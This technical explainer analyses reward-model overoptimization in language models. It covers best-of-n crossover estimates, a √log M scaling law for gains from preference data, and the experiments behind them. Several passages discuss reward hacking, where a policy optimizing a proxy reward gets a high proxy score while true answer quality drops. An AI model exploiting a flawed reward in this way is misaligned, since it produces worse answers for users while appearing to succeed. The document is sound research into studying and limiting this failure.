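In one case, Yano and colleagues used the reward model RAMO to score answers by Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Correct answers had a mean score of −2.8 and a variance of 0.49, and incorrect answers had a mean of −4 and a variance of 1.4. The standard deviations are 0.70 and 1.18, so the formula gives exp[1.44/(2 × 0.233)], or about 22.

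The crossover is only a rough guide to the best n. The third column below is calculated numerically from these means and variances, assuming normally distributed scores and an initial policy that is right half the time. The last column is 50% plus the parabola d(0.48 − 0.23d), chosen to match the results up to n = 1,000.

| n | d | Accuracy with normal scores | Parabola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
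| 2 | 0.44 | 65% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 74% | 75% |
| 22 | 1.46 | 71% | 71% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 59% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 31% | 31% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2% | −28% |

Accuracy is past its peak at n = 22. The parabola stays within about two percentage points of the model's accuracy up to n = 1,000, although nothing in the model is quadratic in d. At n = 60,000 it gives a negative accuracy, which is impossible. A formula can therefore fit well over the first 6 nats when the underlying mechanism is very different, and still fail badly when extrapolated.

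Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 responses for each pair. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming. They scored the responses with six reward models, and correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. Combining their figures for means and variances gives the share of cases in which the normal model predicts each pattern.

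| Predicted pattern | Higher mean | Larger variance | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise, then fall | Correct | Incorrect | 71% |
| Steady improvement | Correct | Correct | 18% |
| Steady decline | Incorrect | Incorrect | 10% |
| Fall, then rise | Incorrect | Correct | 1% |

These predictions are for unlimited n, and the fall can come at an n too large to matter. For the four reward models with full results in the paper's appendix, accuracy averaged over all problems was still rising at n = 8,192. With the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters), it rose from 32.6% at n = 32 to 37.3% at n = 8,192. On the subset of problems where Yano and colleagues identified reward hacking, accuracy with the same model fell from 15.8% to 3.7%, but gains on other problems offset this fall in the average.

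The assumption that scores are normally distributed is also doubtful. In one set of mathematics problems, the same model's scores passed a normality test in 45% of cases for correct answers and 23% for incorrect ones. In the GSM8K example, the scores for both correct and incorrect answers had a longer tail on the low side, so the crossover of 22 is more useful as an illustration of the formula than as a prediction of the real crossover.

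The theory was still useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Yano and colleagues fitted two normal distributions to the scores as responses came in, without knowing which answers were correct, and stopped once n passed the estimated crossover. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reward model and a budget of 8,192 responses, this method used 28% fewer samples with almost no change in overall accuracy. On the reward-hacking problems, it raised accuracy from 3.7% to 7.9%.

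### A bounded gold reward has to level off

Gao and colleagues wrote that the β term leads to an unbounded loss of utility in the limit of optimization. Both formulas fall without limit as d grows. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, the logarithmic formula gives a loss of 8.7 standard deviations at d = 50.

A bounded gold reward can't fall without limit. Khalaf and colleagues assumed a bounded true reward because people usually judge answers with star ratings, numbered scales or preference probabilities. If gold reward varies smoothly with the proxy's ranking, then as n grows, gold reward under best-of-n levels off at the gold reward of the responses the proxy ranks highest. Those responses may be very bad or only slightly worse than average, and a curve fitted around the peak gives little information about which.

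## Adding the amount of preference data

Neither fitted formula includes the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, so that number can affect gold reward only through α and β. Gao and colleagues varied it and found no clean trend in either coefficient. Earlier, Stiennon and colleagues had trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons and found that accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of that number, rising by about 1.1% with each doubling. However, accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't determine how much gold reward a policy gains from optimization.

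Aouad and colleagues, at MIT, proposed a law for the gain in gold reward itself. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest attainable gain grows like

√min(log M, K).

When the KL budget K is small, it limits the gain. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the amount of preference data limits the gain instead, and increasing K brings no further improvement.

### Choosing from a list

The law comes from a model in which a policy chooses one response from a long list. Each response has a gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is admissible (a possible answer) with probability p. Labellers compare M pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the later prompt. The initial policy doesn't depend on the rewards either, so its mean gold reward is μ. The optimized policy can use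 the labels to choose among the admissible responses.

The KL half of the bound is the familiar limit of σ√(2K). The data half has a short proof.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses.
2. The labels carry no information about any other response, so its expected gold reward is still μ. Choosing such a response gains nothing on average.
3. The gain therefore can't exceed the mean of Z, where Z is the largest R − μ among the admissible responses that labellers compared, or zero if none of them beats μ. (R is a response's gold reward.)
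4. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are admissible. For any positive t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over those responses. Taking the mean gives E[e^(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM·e^(t²σ²/2), which is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2).
5. The exponential is convex, so E[e^(tZ)] is at least e^(t·E[Z]). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

The last expression is the one from the KL derivation, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of the KL divergence. Choosing the best t and combining the two halves gives

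gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The data limit is generous because step 3 gives the policy the exact gold reward of every compared response, while a label only shows which of two responses is better.

To show that a policy can achieve gains of this order, Aouad and colleagues concentrated the comparisons on a few responses. They took about √(2M) responses and compared every pair once, so 100,000 comparisons rank 447 responses completely. The policy draws a random group of at most e^K admissible responses from this ranking and returns the best. Picking one member of a group of s equally likely responses costs at most log s nats, so the policy stays within its budget. If p√(2M) is at least 4, the gain is at least a constant times

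σ√min{K, log(p√(2M))}.

With noisy labels, the responses were ranked by the share of comparisons each one won. The result has the same form, but its constant depends on the amount of noise.

The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √2 when K and M are very large. The gap is wider at realistic sizes. The table assumes σ = 1, p = 0.1, noiseless labels and an unlimited KL budget.

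| Comparisons, M | Upper limit on the gain | Gain from ranking √(2M) responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 3.90 | 1.69 |
| 100,000 | 4.45 | 2.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.94 | 2.63 |

### How large a KL budget the data support

Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL budget K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget misses some of the possible improvement, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Under this rule, K increases by 2.3 nats when the number of comparisons grows tenfold. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is close to log n − 1 when n is large, so n should grow in proportion to M.

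The rule describes how the budget should grow, but setting the budget for a particular dataset would require a value for p. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts, and they did not estimate it.

The warning about larger budgets also doesn't follow from the theorem. In the lower-bound construction, the proxy is each response's expected gold reward given the labels. Mean gold reward therefore equals mean proxy reward for any policy that uses only the labels and the prompt, so optimizing the proxy harder can never lower mean gold reward. The argument for stopping near log(pM) relies on experiments in which real proxies were overoptimized.

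### The experiment

The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training prompts were 1,000 opening messages from Arena, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. About a third concerned coding. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model served as the initial policy and wrote 600 responses to each prompt. The researchers divided these into 300 pairs per prompt for the gold model to label. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by raising the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000.

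They tested each proxy on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. For best-of-n, they estimated mean gold reward with the same subset averages as in 2022, for n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats). They recorded the highest gain for each proxy and fitted a + b·f(M) to the results from ten checkpoints, trying four choices of f. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noiseless labels, the fits were as follows.

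| f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

They repeated the fits with larger proxies, with noisy labels and with exponential tilting in place of best-of-n. The noisy labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless ones. Across all ten settings, the R² for √log M ranged from 0.947 to 0.992. The abstract gives a range of 97% to 99%, which covers only the six noiseless settings.

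### Square root of a logarithm, or just a logarithm

The fits are strong evidence that gains grow much more slowly than √M. They are weaker evidence that gains follow √log M rather than log M, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. If the curves are made to match at M = 600 and M = 300,000, they differ between those points by at most about 4% of the total rise. Even if ten evenly spaced results followed √log M exactly, a fit with log M would have an R² of 0.998.

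For the smallest proxy, paired tests showed no significant difference in fit between log M and √log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. Its R² was 0.954 for best-of-n and 0.949 for tilting, compared with 0.951 and 0.947 for √log M. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √log M fitted better, and the differences were statistically significant. For the 4-billion-parameter proxy with tilting, R² was 0.970 for √log M and 0.963 for log M.

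But √log M also fitted the larger proxies less well in absolute terms. With noiseless labels and best-of-n, its R² fell from 0.992 to 0.989 and then 0.972 as the proxy grew. Both trends would appear if gains for larger proxies flattened faster than √log M, since log M would then fit even worse. The fits can't show whether this happened, because none of the four functions flattens faster than √log M. Aouad and colleagues also didn't test a small power of M, such as M^0.1, which would look much like log M here.

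The choice between √log M and log M matters for extrapolation. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by 40%, and another tenfold increase in comparisons would raise it by about 9%. If it were proportional to log M, the same increases would raise it by 97% and 18%. The fitted intercept a changes these percentages and has no counterpart in the theorem.

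### What M measures in the experiment

The model assumes that all rewards are independent, so a label gives information only about the two responses compared. In the experiment, none of the test prompts appeared in training, and the proxies scored responses that no one had compared. Step 2 of the proof would give such responses an expected gain of zero. This difference between the model and the experiment matters more than the choice of curve.

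The proxies achieved gains, because they learned features of good answers that carry over to new text. The model does not include such features. It represents generalization only through p, by letting the same response answer several prompts.

The lower bound also requires comparing every response in a small set with every other, but each training response in the experiment appeared in only one pair. If rewards were independent, winning a single comparison would raise a response's expected gold reward by 0.56σ, and adding more separate pairs could not raise the gain above that. So the theorem doesn't explain why gains kept growing with M in this experiment. The agreement supports √log M as a description of the data, but it is much weaker evidence that reward optimization works like choosing from a list of independent rewards.

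Two other quantities increased along with M. One is the number of prompts, since each prompt contributed 300 comparisons. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) varied the numbers of prompts and responses separately for mathematics reward models, with 11,000 questions and up to 40 solutions to each. At a given dataset size, training on more questions gave better best-of-n results than training on more solutions per question, and the advantage was larger at n = 64 than at n = 4. If the same holds for comparisons of chat responses, 30 comparisons on each of 10,000 prompts would give a higher peak than 300 on each of 1,000, although M is 300,000 in both cases.

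The number of training steps also increased with the amount of data. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the proxy with M = 600 received one update and the one with M = 300,000 received 500. Extra steps on the same data didn't help in the 2022 experiment, but that test started from 2,000 comparisons and more than one update, so a single update may still leave a proxy undertrained.

### Normal rewards and trained policies

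Real gold rewards were not normally distributed. Aouad and colleagues examined the scores for four test prompts, and all four had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. The upper bound is largely unaffected, since its proof works for any sub-Gaussian reward. Because of the skew, however, the gain need not approach the theoretical value of √2σ per unit of √log M, even when the curve has the right shape.

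The tests with exponential tilting are not fully independent of the best-of-n tests, because both use the same 8,192 responses per prompt. Aouad and colleagues reweighted these responses and calculated the weighted average of gold reward. This approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty without training a policy. PPO and GRPO fell well short of that ideal in the experiments at Apple, and a trained policy can produce responses that would almost never appear in a sample of 8,192. Aouad and colleagues left tests with policy training and with human preferences to future work.

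### The height of the peak and the decline after it

The fits use only the highest point of each gold-reward curve. The law describes how that height changes with M. For a fixed M, its curve rises with √K and then stays flat. It has no term that lowers gold reward, so it can't replace the β terms in the fitted formulas.

If the advice about K also gives the location of the peak, the law implies how α and β change with M. For best-of-n, the peak is at distance d = α/(2β), and its height is α/2 times that distance. If height and distance both grow like √log M, then α is constant and β is proportional to 1/√log M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would lower β by 29%. For reinforcement learning, the height divided by the distance is β, so β would be constant and α would rise slowly. Aouad and colleagues plotted complete best-of-n curves for several values of M but didn't fit α and β, so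 these predictions are untested.

The list model needs a further assumption to produce a decline in reward, because optimizing a useless proxy in that model gives an average response with reward μ, the same as the initial policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, studied a related model in which most possible outcomes are much worse than the starting point. A capable agent that optimizes a poor proxy then reaches a nearly arbitrary outcome and loses most of the value it started with. An agent that acts at random does far less harm because it cannot reach unusual outcomes. They proved that avoiding such losses can require the proxy to contain an impractically large amount of information about the true reward, unless something limits the agent's capabilities. M comparisons supply at most M bits of this information.

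Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used the size of the proxy's errors to prove that best-of-n performance can degrade once n passes a critical value. They measured the errors by ε², the mean squared difference between proxy and true reward over the initial policy's responses. ε can be small even when the proxy makes rare, large errors. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy gives a score of 1 to a worthless 1% of responses (true reward 0) and scores all others correctly, below 1. Then ε is only 0.1, but best-of-10 returns a worthless response about 10% of the time and best-of-100 does so about 63% of the time.

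More comparisons would normally reduce ε and allow a larger n, which fits the advice to increase the budget as the data grows. But Huang and colleagues took the proxy as given, so they did not relate ε to M. They also proposed a sampling method that penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily than KL divergence does. On GSM8K, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, but it did not fall with their method.
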